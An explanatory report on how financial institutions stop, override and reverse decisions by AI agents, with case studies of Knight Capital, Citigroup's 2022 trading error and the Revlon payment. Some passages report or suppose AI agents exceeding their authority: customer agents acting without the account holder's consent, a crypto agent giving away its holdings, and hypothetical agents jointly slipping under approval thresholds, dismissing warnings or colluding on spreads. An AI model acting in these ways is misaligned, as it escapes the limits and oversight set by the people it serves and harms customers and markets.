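# Reversing and overriding decisions made by AI agents in financial institutions

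## What it means to reverse or override an agent's decision

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions about payments, an agent with the right credentials can send them. Banks, insurers and trading firms are starting to let agents place orders, refuse credit and close alerts about suspicious transactions. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that existing regulation tends to assume a static system whose effects reach the world through a human user. Agents do not fit that assumption, and money may already have moved by the time a person reviews what an agent has done.

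An *override* occurs when a person blocks a system's decision or replaces it with their own. A *reversal* restores the state that existed before an action took effect. One often happens without the other. For example, a bank can overrule an agent's decision to pay someone but fail to get the money back.

### What agents do in financial institutions now

In July 2026 DBS (2026), Singapore's largest bank, announced that DBS Joy, its assistant for corporate customers, had become "fully agentic" in Singapore, where the bank has 350,000 corporate users. In the bank's examples, a customer asks whether a payment to a supplier went through, or how much the company paid in fees. The agent only retrieves records and assembles an answer, so there is nothing to undo. The bank planned to extend DBS digibot, its assistant for individuals, in the last quarter of 2026 to tasks such as requesting a fee waiver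 and blocking or replacing a card. Both assistants use their agentic functions only after the customer has logged in, and only on instructions that the customer initiates.

In August 2026 DBS gave about 1,500 of its relationship managers and credit risk managers agents that draft credit memos, the papers that inform a decision to lend to a company. finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*, citing the bank's statement, reports that the agents perform more than 70 tasks and draw on annual reports, industry research and internal records. According to The Asian Banker, the agents produce a first draft and bankers remain responsible for refining it.

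PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report of June 2025, describes two agents at BNY, an American bank. One validates payment instructions. The other finds weaknesses in the bank's systems, writes code to patch them and asks a human manager for approval. BNY has since reported that 20,000 employees are building agents on its in-house platform, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026).

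Agents that move money on their own are rarer. TechRound reports that Santander and Mastercard have completed Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent within a regulated framework. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that the broker Robinhood launched agentic trading in May 2026. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) write in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, an International Monetary Fund note, that adoption in payments generally "remains at an early stage".

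These deployments differ in the person's role. With a *human-in-the-loop*, a person approves each decision before it takes effect, as BNY's managers do with code patches. With a *human-on-the-loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in when needed. Hsu and colleagues' example is a trade-surveillance agent that closes low-scoring alerts and escalates any that involve a restricted security. Card-fraud screening gives a person even less chance to intervene, since the model approves or declines a purchase within milliseconds.

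Institutions usually set limits on top of this. An agent's *mandate* is the stated limits within which it may act. An *approval trigger* is a condition, such as an amount or a new payee, on which the agent must stop and ask a person, and the Financial Stability Board's guidance deals with where to put such triggers. Formal policy seems to lag behind use. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, looked at 75 large US money managers that disclose AI use in regulatory filings and found that only 24 report a formal governance policy. (Their more dramatic figure, that 88% of finance professionals have no working governance framework for agents, comes from a self-selected LinkedIn poll and deserves little weight.)

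### Stopping, overriding, reversing and contesting

When a bank says that people can always step in, it may mean any of four things. Suppose an agent handles credit applications, and a corrupted income field leads it to refuse customers it should accept.

An operations manager notices the refusals and halts the agent with a *kill switch*, a mechanism that immediately stops or restricts a system and is also used in automated trading. This prevents further refusals but does not help customers the agent has already refused.

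A loan officer overrides an agent's decision when they open one pending application, disagree with the agent's refusal and approve the loan. This is easy if the refusal has not yet gone out, because the wrong decision never takes effect.

For another customer, the officer steps in after the agent has sent the refusal and cut an existing credit line. The bank must now reverse the decision by restoring the line, correcting the record and writing to the customer, but this may not undo the effects of anything that happened in the meantime.

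The customer, who has only a letter, can contest the outcome by asking the bank to review it or by complaining, but she cannot halt the agent or edit the record herself. Her complaint may lead the bank to override the decision, reverse it or pay her something, or it may change nothing.

An institution that is good at one of these acts may be poor at the others. A bank could have an excellent kill switch but no practical way to find the customers the agent had already turned down. Under Hsu and colleagues' standard of evidence for agents that act without real-time approval, an institution should show how it limits damage, preserves data, rolls back changes and recovers, as well as how it halts dangerous actions.

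### Four grades of reversibility

The easiest case is an action that the institution cancels before it takes effect. For example, a person might withdraw a payment that is queued for release or a trade that is still inside its cancellation window. At this stage, overriding the agent's decision achieves everything that reversing it would.

The next category is actions that have taken effect but whose effects the institution can fully undo. One example involves human error rather than an AI agent. Финансы Mail's *Citibank по ошибке перевел клиенту 81 трлн долларов* (2025), a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes how Citi mistakenly credited a client with $81 trillion. Two employees had handled the transfer, which was approved the day after it was entered. A third employee spotted the error and cancelled the transfer within 90 minutes, and the bank had its funds back some hours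 later. According to the newspaper's source, the money never left the bank. Keeping the money inside the bank would help just as much with an agent's mistake, because a bank can correct its own books without an outsider's consent. An agent's errors may be harder to detect, however, because they may be numerous, small and plausible, whereas Citi's staff had one absurd number to notice.

Other actions cannot be undone, and the firm can only offer *compensation* for them, through a refund, an opposite trade or other redress. Suppose an agent buys 10,000 shares at $50 by mistake and the firm sells them an hour later at $49.40. The firm again holds no shares, but it has lost $6,000 and other traders have seen its orders. A wrongly refused mortgage is harder to put right. If the bank approves the loan a month later, after another buyer has bought the house, the bank and the customer may still disagree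 about what the house was worth to the customer.

Some losses cannot be recovered. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) describes Lobstar Wilde, an agent that an OpenAI employee created to trade cryptocurrency. When a social media user asked it for a small donation, the agent transferred its entire holding of a memecoin, worth $441,000. The amount is uncertain, because AI Productivity's *AI Agent Tried to Send $4, Accidentally Transferred $250K From Its Treasury* puts the loss at about $250,000. A blockchain transfer has no operator who can recall it. This was one person's experiment and did not involve a bank. A bank that sent an ordinary payment could at least contact the other bank, but an institution that gave an agent control of crypto assets would face the same problem as the bot's owner.

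Hsu and colleagues sort agents' actions into twelve classes by reversibility. The table lists seven of them and adds a last column showing the outcome an institution can realistically hope for.

| Action | Example | Rating by Hsu and colleagues | Realistic outcome after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft for a person | Credit memo, draft filing | Fully reversible | Cancelled before effect |
| Write to internal records | Case note | Reversible | Fully restored, if nobody has relied on it |
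| Commit internally | Closing a case | Semi-reversible | Restored by reopening, minus the lost time |
| Bounded transaction | Card block, trade in a cancellation window | Partially reversible | Cancelled or restored if quick, otherwise compensated |
| External communication | Notice to a customer | Hard to reverse | A correction, perhaps with compensation |
| Move funds | Wire release | Irreversible | Restored only with luck or the recipient's help |
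| Regulatory filing | Suspicious-activity report | Irreversible, with legal effect | A later correction; the filing remains a fact |

An action can also become harder to reverse as time passes. A clerk might be able to cancel a payment at ten o'clock but need the recipient's cooperation to reverse it at noon. The legal cutoff is *finality*, the point after which nobody can revoke a payment or trade under the rules that govern it. After finality, getting the money back takes a new transaction, which the other side may decline to make.

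### Approval does not make an action reversible

A dangerous action can still be dangerous after a person approves it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) explains why by separating two properties of an agent, each with five levels. *Autonomy* is how much the agent does without human involvement, from carrying out single commands to running by itself under observation. *Agency* is what the agent can perceive and affect, from reasoning over a supplied text to making final changes in an official record. At the fourth level of agency, an agent makes changes that are easy to reverse, such as drafts and pending records, while at the fifth it makes changes that are hard to reverse, such as payments.

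Reversibility belongs on the agency scale. It depends on what the tool does and how hard the action is to undo in practice, not on who authorised it. Suppose $50,000 is wired to the wrong company. Once the transfer is final, the bank has the same trouble getting the money back whether an agent released it alone or a treasurer read and approved it. The treasurer's review made the error less likely but no easier to undo. Citi's mistaken $81 trillion credit fits this argument, since human approval failed to catch the error and the bank recovered because the money was still on its own books.

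Hsu and colleagues reach a similar ranking based on risk. Looking only at the type of action, they rate a fully autonomous agent that can only read as safer than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. They add that sensitive data can make the read-only agent much riskier.

One-click approval is a weak check because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. Hsu and colleagues would therefore classify an agent by its approval logs. If reviewers accept every proposal within seconds and without edits, the agent counts as one that acts largely by itself, even if its settings require human approval.

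Changing the action itself can make it easier to reverse. Safin and Balta describe one way to do this, which they call *write staging*. The agent writes to a provisional record, and a separate step later makes that record official. If someone finds an error in between, they can discard the provisional record and leave the official one unchanged. A payment, for example, could wait in a pending queue for an hour. The method needs a system of record that supports the two steps, or an extra layer that imitates them and adds delay. Staging only gives people time to catch an error, so if nobody checks an incorrect payment during that hour, it still goes out.

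Safin and Balta's argument is conceptual, and they have not measured how much staging reduces losses. Neither of their two worked examples, both from the public sector, uses staging. In one, an agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible office. Safin and Balta count sending the email as reversible, partly because the recipient can catch a mistake. Hsu and colleagues rate messages to customers and third parties as hard to reverse. Both ratings seem right, because reversibility depends so much on the recipient. A colleague can return a misdirected file, but a bank can't make a customer forget reading that it is closing her account.

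In October 2026 several US banks were blocking outside AI agents to which customers had given their passwords. NDTV's *Top US Banks Block AI Agents* cites a person in the banking industry as saying that transactions by these agents cannot count as unauthorised if the customer shared the credentials. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) reports that Wells Fargo and Citi now hold customers responsible for mistakes by agents they let into their accounts, though a single outlet is weak evidence for a claim about contract terms. Who authorised an action can therefore greatly affect compensation, but it does not reverse the payment.

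### Why later decisions raise the cost of undoing an earlier one

Suppose an agent misreads a company's accounts on Monday and records the company as a high credit risk. Correcting the grade that day would take one edit. On Tuesday a second agent uses the grade to cut the company's credit line. On Wednesday the company's payment to a supplier fails, and on Thursday the supplier demands cash in advance. The bank's monitoring system then counts the failed payment as new evidence of high risk, so the false grade appears to have some support. By Friday the same edit would repair very little of the damage.

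To undo all this, the bank must first find every decision that relied on the grade. It must then correct them in the right order, because if it restores the credit line before fixing the grade, the second agent will cut the line again. The bank can apologise to the supplier, which acted reasonably on what it saw, but cannot order it to offer credit.

Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for the consultancy Deloitte, give hypothetical examples of the same pattern among several agents. In one, an agent that checks customers' identities learns a false rule, and its output misleads the agents that look for money laundering. In another, one agent proceeds as if another had completed a step that never happened. The first example adds a difficulty that ordinary databases do not have, because if the false rule is in the agent's memory, the agent will keep making errors even after its past records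 are corrected.

Tracing the damage requires a *decision record*, the stored evidence from which someone can later reconstruct a decision. For the company in the illustration, the record would have to show which grade the second agent read, and when. This is harder when several agents are involved. One may retrieve the data, a second construct a transaction and a third submit it, so no single log contains the whole decision. Safin and Balta warn that errors by a subordinate agent are harder to attribute than errors in a direct human decision. The bank also needs *institutional memory*, the knowledge, in staff and records, of how people do the work and why they made past decisions. The log may show that the second agent read the risk grade, but somebody who knows the business has to remember that the collections team uses the grade too.

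### Reaction time

For a run of wrong actions, the loss depends heavily on *reaction time*, the time from a wrong action to the moment the system stops. It has three parts: detecting the problem, deciding what to do and stopping the system. With payments, a simple formula gives the loss:

loss = payments per minute × amount of each × reaction time in minutes × share not recovered

In a hypothetical case, an agent sends 30 wrong payments a minute, each for $4,000, so $120,000 leaves the bank every minute. The bank takes 10 minutes to detect the problem and another 2 to decide to stop the agent and do so. Over those 12 minutes, $1.44 million leaves. If the bank recovers 70% of it, it loses $432,000.

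If the bank buys a kill switch that works instantly, and someone uses it as soon as the problem is detected, reaction time falls to 10 minutes, $1.2 million leaves and the loss is $360,000. If the bank instead keeps its two-minute stop and halves the detection time, reaction time falls to 7 minutes, $840,000 leaves and the loss is $252,000. Faster detection saves $180,000, compared with $72,000 for the instant stop.

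Shortening detection saves more in this example because it has more minutes to cut, and each minute costs $36,000 after recoveries. A bank that notices trouble within a minute but then takes ten to find someone with the authority to act should speed up the decision first. But there is some reason to expect slow detection with agents, because each $4,000 payment may look valid and fall below the amount that triggers approval. Goss and colleagues imagine a group of agents that together get around approval thresholds while each step complies with policy, which an alarm that checks payments one at a time would miss.

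The formula keeps the recovered share fixed at 70%, but a recipient who has had the money for ten minutes has had more chance to move it on than one who has had it for five. Faster detection would therefore save more than the example shows. Capping the payment rate also reduces the loss, without requiring a quick reaction. With the original 12-minute reaction time, a cap of 10 payments a minute cuts the loss to $144,000, though it also delays legitimate payments.

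### The public record of agent incidents in finance

The public record is limited, and the reports that follow, from 2025 and 2026, document no case in which a bank's, insurer's or trading firm's own AI agent took a harmful action that was hard to undo.

The closest examples involve customers' agents. In October 2026 US banks reported finding third-party agents operating in customers' accounts. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reports that most were following their users' instructions without the bank's permission, but that some appeared to act without authorisation, for instance by calling a bank with a complaint before consulting the account holder. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed reports of customers losing money, and Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its systems. The episode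 has nonetheless shaped policy. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America's chief executive said the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a human authorises money leaving an account.

Writers warning the financial industry about AI agents have had to borrow examples from elsewhere. Damle (2025), in *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?*, fears a disaster in finance on the scale of the Boeing 737 Max, and opens with an agent at a health-technology firm that exposed the records of more than 483,000 patients. Aldridge and Krawciw support their framework for finance with three documented cases: a trading strategy that uses a language model to read news, the collapse of a $45 billion fund under human discretion, and a ruling that held an airline liable for its chatbot's statements. ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountancy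 body, cites a Financial Times report that an Amazon coding agent disrupted a cloud-computing tool for 13 hours. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and said that any developer tool could have had the same problem.

This offers little reassurance. Most of the agents that institutions have described retrieve information, draft documents or wait for approval, so they have had little opportunity to do anything irreversible. An error that a bank catches and repairs in its own books may also never become public. The Citi credit is widely known because a newspaper found out about it.

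## Stopping automated trading: Knight Capital and Citigroup

Trading firms have long used software that places orders faster than people can follow, and regulators have documented in detail how two firms struggled to stop it. At Knight Capital in 2012, order-routing software ran obsolete code. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader typed a number into the wrong box. Neither case involved an AI agent. Both firms eventually stopped the orders but lost money on the trades they had already made.

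### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight was an American broker whose trading, for itself and its customers, made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, SMARS, split customers' orders (parent orders) into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges and other venues. The main source on the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

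The trouble began with a function called Power Peg, which sent out child orders and counted the shares traded so that it could stop once it had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked afterward. If anything switched the function on again, it would keep sending orders after filling the parent order.

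In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe only if no server still had the old code. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

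When the programme started, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the same flag made the eighth run Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, roughly 1,500 a second.

Knight had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked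 it to any control that could stop orders. The monitoring screen displayed no limits and raised no alarms. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

The technology team then looked for the fault while the router, SMARS, stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Restoring the old software activated Power Peg on those servers too, because customers' orders now arrived with the flag set. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped the faulty orders even without a correct diagnosis, and the SEC faulted Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to do that.

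By the time the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It was also short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. Knight built them in 45 minutes, but the final loss also depended on the prices at which it got out. Knight paid another $12 million to settle the charges. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which governs brokers' controls on the orders they send to exchanges.

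### Why most of Knight's trades stood

An exchange can cancel a trade after it has happened, which would have truly reversed Knight's trades. US exchanges do this under rules on "clearly erroneous" executions. A trade qualifies only if its price was far enough from a reference price, so proof of a mistake is not enough. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, the exchanges adopted fixed thresholds. The threshold was 30% for an event that affected as many stocks as Knight's. According to press reports at the time, the New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least that much.

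Knight's orders distorted prices in many more stocks than the six in which trades were cancelled. The SEC found 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading volume. The trades in at least 31 of them stood.

The threshold is high because cancelling a trade also affects the other party. Suppose a pension fund sold shares to Knight at $10.60 that had opened at $10, and spent the proceeds on a different stock. If the exchange cancelled the sale an hour later, the fund would get back shares it no longer wanted and owe money it had already spent. Cancellation would shift the cost of Knight's error to a party that had done nothing wrong, and give firms less reason to check their orders. The rule therefore leaves the losses from most mistakes with the firm that made them, so that everyone else can rely on a completed trade.

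### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Two UK regulators investigated Citigroup's error, and each published a *Final Notice* in 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees market conduct. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms.

On the morning of a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's trade. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units, each worth about $7,700, which created a basket of orders worth $444 billion.

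The screen displayed the correct total in several places, but the trader checked only one field, which depended on an outside price feed. Because the feed was down, the field used a price of minus 1 and displayed minus 58,000,000, which looked right. The missing data also made another safeguard ineffective, because the warning about the basket's total value carried a note that the value could not be found.

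At 08:56 the system showed 711 warnings in a single pop-up window, with only the first 18 visible. The trader could cancel the whole basket or override every dismissible warning at once without scrolling down, and chose to override. Sixty-five of the warnings were about *hard blocks*, limits that a trader cannot override, and these blocks stopped part of the basket. Another window then showed the value of the rest, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

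| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Refused by the execution system (missing data, closed markets) | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended automatically after they began to execute | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to execute when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

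Slow execution limited much of the damage. Unlike Power Peg, Citigroup's algorithm spread each order over the day in line with normal trading volumes, so in about 14 minutes Citigroup sold less than 1% of the $189 billion that had reached the algorithm. Even so, the sales coincided with a sharp drop in several European markets, and an index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes.

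The monitoring staff did not find the error. The staff of the desk that normally monitored these orders were on leave, and those on the covering desk did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. They called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why the market was falling, but did not at first connect the fall to their own firm. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out nearly all the relevant alerts. That team sent an email at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later.

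The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while checking the desk's overall exposure for another reason, then needed several attempts to cancel the order, succeeding at 09:10:30. Detecting the mistake therefore took about ten minutes, and deciding what to do and stopping the order took another three and a half. Citigroup lost $48 million on the incident. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

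### From pre-trade limits to kill switches

A firm can first catch a bad order with a *pre-trade limit*, a check that software applies before the order leaves the firm. The simplest kind caps the size or price of a single order. Such a cap would have done little at Knight, where executions averaged about 100 shares and only the total was excessive. The SEC pointed to two checks that could have caught the problem. One compares the orders leaving the router with the orders that entered it. The other stops all new orders once the firm's overall exposure passes a set amount.

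Where a firm checks its orders also matters. Knight screened orders for errors before they reached SMARS, but the error arose inside SMARS. The US market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to have controls that prevent orders above preset capital limits, orders outside price or size limits, and apparent duplicates. The SEC found that Knight needed such a control immediately before orders went to the market. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify the controls each year. Knight's chief executive had signed a statement that the firm had "processes" to comply, which the SEC considered weaker than the required certification.

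Firms must then decide who can overrule a limit. A *soft block* is a warning that the trader can dismiss. Firms use soft blocks because some very large orders are genuine. Citigroup's London desk had a soft block on baskets above $100 million but no hard block on a basket's total value. Its New York desk had used such a hard block since 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same control in London would have stopped the whole basket.

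Eleven days after the incident, Citigroup introduced a hard block in London at $4 billion. The block would stop another $444 billion basket, but it would still let through a $3.9 billion basket entered in place of a $58 million one. A hard block only caps the size of a mistake, so a firm must set it close to the size of the orders it expects. Citigroup also cut the limit on each stock order within a basket from $2 billion to $250 million, which would catch many smaller errors.

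RTS 6, the EU's detailed rules for firms that use trading algorithms, allows a firm to release an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances. The firm's risk function must first verify the order, and a designated person must authorise it. Someone other than the trader must therefore look at the order, whereas at Citigroup the person who made the mistake also dismissed the warnings about it.

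Limits also lose their value if nobody maintains them. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup raised the price movement that triggered a suspension of trading in a stock from 5% to 15%. It did not review the new threshold until after the incident two years later. The PRA also found that traders elsewhere in the business had made 985 changes to a size limit without the approval that the firm's policy required.

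If a bad order gets past the limits, the firm can still cancel whatever part of it has not yet traded. RTS 6 requires firms to have a *kill functionality* that can immediately cancel, as an emergency measure, any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues they are connected to. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order, so that they can stop one source without shutting down the rest. The market access rule has no provision called a kill functionality and works mainly by keeping bad orders out of the market.

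The requirement covers only unexecuted orders. Citigroup's trader eventually cancelled the basket, which removed orders worth many billions of dollars but did not reverse the sale of $1.4 billion of shares. A firm also has to stop the source of the orders. If Knight had cancelled every open order while SMARS was still running, the router would have sent more within a fraction of a second.

### Getting out of the position

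After the orders stop, the firm still owns the shares it bought and owes the shares it sold short. Suppose a faulty algorithm buys 500,000 shares of a stock that normally trades at $20. Its buying pushes the price up to $21, and the firm pays $20.50 on average, or $10.25 million. Someone presses the kill switch, the buying stops and the price drifts back to $20. If the firm now sells everything quickly, it pushes the price down to $19 and receives $19.50 on average, or $9.75 million, so it loses $500,000 even though the kill switch worked.

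The firm could sell over several days to avoid pushing the price down, but no method of selling removes both that risk and the risk that the price falls while the firm waits. At $20 a share it would lose $250,000, half as much as if it sold at once. But if bad news took 5% off the price in the meantime, it would lose another $500,000 and end up worse off.

Knight lost about 7% of the combined value of its long and short positions, and Citigroup lost a little over 3% of the value of what it sold. The comparison is rough because the markets and the kinds of error differed, but it suggests why the size of a position when trading stops matters so much. At Knight's rate of loss, each extra $100 million of unwanted shares would have cost about $7 million.

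Stopping an order can itself create an unwanted position. In an earlier Citigroup incident, in May 2018, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price, so that the two trades offset each other. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. According to the PRA, staff split up the purchase and bought 2 million shares in time, but did not notice until after the close that the sale had been rejected. The purchase had pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning and left the bank with a $2.7 million loss. A kill switch that stops only one side of a hedged trade could leave a bank with a similar unhedged position.

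People with complete control over their trades can face the same costs. Situational Awareness was a hedge fund that used borrowed money to bet on companies that stood to gain from AI. CNN's *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* (Buchwald, 2026) reports that after AI stocks fell in July 2026, the fund had to sell most of its public holdings, many at a steep discount, to a larger rival, Citadel. The Decoder's *Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not* attributes the forced sale partly to margin calls, which are lenders' demands for more cash or collateral when a borrower's investments lose value.

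Nothing in these reports suggests that an AI agent chose the fund's trades. The fund's managers could override any decision they had made. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B*, relaying CNBC, reports that three large banks worked with the fund to reduce its positions in an orderly way, and that its brokers were already offering the positions to potential buyers. Buyers who know that a seller has to sell can ask for a lower price.

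Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports the fund's third-quarter loss after fees. That figure includes the fall in the stocks themselves, magnified by borrowing, so it does not measure the cost of the hurried exit alone. An institution whose agent had built a similar position would probably have to exit on similar terms, however quickly it had switched the agent off.

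### When an AI model chooses the trades

Existing trading rules still apply when the algorithm is an AI model. The FCA uses the EU's definition of algorithmic trading, which covers trading where a computer algorithm automatically determines parameters such as whether to place an order, when, at what price or in what quantity, with limited or no human intervention. An agent that trades by itself meets that definition, so a firm running one would need the same kill functionality as for any other algorithm.

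The rules apply less clearly to an agent that only suggests trades for a person to approve, but Citigroup's experience indicates that a firm using one could not ignore them. A human entered Citigroup's order, and the PRA still expected the order-entry system to block serious errors because that system fed an algorithm.

Some controls would work less well if an AI model chose the trades. Knight's and Citigroup's orders did not match what was intended: Knight's 212 customer orders had already been filled, and Citigroup's trader meant to sell $58 million. Software can check for that kind of mismatch. If an AI model decides what to buy and how much, there may be no instruction to compare its order with, only a mandate that permits a range of trades. A model could misread a company's results and buy $30 million of its shares, within every limit and at a fair price. A check for duplicates or typing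 errors would not catch that mistake, though caps on total exposure would still limit the losses.

Soft blocks are meant to make someone reconsider, but they may not work on an agent that has misunderstood its task. The agent could read all 711 warnings in a moment, which the trader did not do, but it may judge them by the same misunderstanding and dismiss them. Sending the warnings to a person outside the agent's workflow, as RTS 6 requires for blocked orders, avoids this. It would also be sensible to deny the agent the power to change its own limits, given what Citigroup's traders did with theirs.

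A person who takes over from a trading agent also needs to know what it was trying to do. Knight's staff lost time because one account mixed positions from several sources, so a firm could start by giving each agent its own account. The firm would also need a record of which holdings hedge each other. Otherwise the person might sell one side of a hedge and increase the firm's risk while trying to reduce it.

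Evidence about how AI models behave when they trade is still thin. *Regulatory considerations regarding accelerated use of AI in securities market* (Lim, Singh and Stobo, 2025) is a technical note for the International Monetary Fund. According to Digital Watch's summary, *IMF calls for stronger AI regulation in global securities markets*, one risk discussed in the note is that autonomous trading agents may collude without explicit coordination by widening spreads, the gaps between the prices at which they buy and sell. This is a possible risk, not a documented case. A kill switch at a single firm would be a poor remedy for such collusion. Each agent could be within its limits and profitable, so its owner would have no obvious reason to stop it, and the harm would fall on other investors.

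Supervisors have begun to address AI trading directly. In May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the global body of securities regulators, published a toolkit for overseeing firms' use of AI, including agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) lists the toolkit's four areas as governance and risk management, outside suppliers, disclosure, and recordkeeping and reporting. The toolkit includes sample questions for supervisors to ask firms and suggests ways to track AI use, such as inspections and surveys. It is not binding, unlike RTS 6 and the market access rule.

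Supervisors are better able to examine a firm's controls in advance, or reconstruct a failure later, than to stop a failure in progress. In IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), only a few authorities reported that they could monitor markets in real time. Knight's orders ran for 45 minutes and Citigroup's for 14. During a failure that short, most supervisors would have to rely on the firm to stop its own system.

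## Recovering payments: Citibank's errors and payments by AI agents

A bank that has paid the wrong party can recover the money only from whoever now holds it, whereas a trading firm with unwanted shares can sell them to anyone, at a cost. Citibank, Citigroup's main banking unit, sent almost $900 million by mistake in August 2020 and took more than two years to recover all of it. Citigroup reversed its mistaken $81 trillion credit of April 2024 within hours. Both were human errors that involved no AI agent.

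### The Revlon payment, 11 August 2020

The fullest account is the 2022 ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Citibank v. Brigade Capital Management*. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. The loan was not due until September 2023. On 11 August 2020, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest accrued so far. Citibank meant to send them $7.8 million in total.

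Its loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. The easiest method was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, which triggered the interest payments, and to direct the principal of $894 million to a "wash account", which kept the money inside the bank. By default, Flexcube sent every payment out as a wire. To override this, staff had to tick three boxes, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account's number for each. The employee who entered the transaction ticked only PRINCIPAL.

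Citibank required three people to handle such a payment. A contractor in India entered it, his manager checked it and a senior manager in Delaware approved it. All three wrongly believed that the PRINCIPAL box was enough to keep the principal in the bank, so neither review caught the mistake. The manager in India then saw a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not show the amount. He expected the interest to leave, so he clicked "yes".

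Approval by a second person is a widely recommended control, and Citibank had a third person approve the payment as well. It would have helped more if one of them had compared the total leaving the bank with the money Revlon had sent for interest, which they could have done without understanding the boxes in Flexcube. The same comparison would help when agents check each other's work, because three agents built on one model could misread a screen in the same way, and comparing two totals does not depend on how they read it.

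The wires went out at about 6 p.m. The manager in India found the error at about 9 the next morning, while checking the previous day's transactions for mismatches. Staff first blamed the software and wrote to technical support. Citibank sent its first recall notices at about 2:25 p.m., more than five hours after the discovery. As at Knight, staff lost time looking for the cause when they could already have acted to limit the damage.

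### Why some lenders could refuse to return the money

Managers acting for about 200 lenders returned $385 million. Ten others, who managed about $500 million of the debt, refused. They had a strong incentive to keep the money, because Revlon appeared insolvent and its loan was trading at 20% to 30% of face value. A lender that returned $10 million would have been left with a claim worth $2 million to $3 million. Nine of the ten had also just authorised a lawsuit accusing Revlon and Citibank of improperly stripping the loan of collateral.

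New York law normally requires the recipient of a mistaken payment to return it. Under an exception called *discharge for value*, a creditor may keep money that pays off a debt if it did not mislead the payer and had no notice of the mistake. New York's highest court applied the exception in *Banque Worms* in 1991. A company had told its bank to repay a lender, then changed its mind, but the bank sent the lender nearly $2 million anyway. The court let the lender keep the money because the debt was due.

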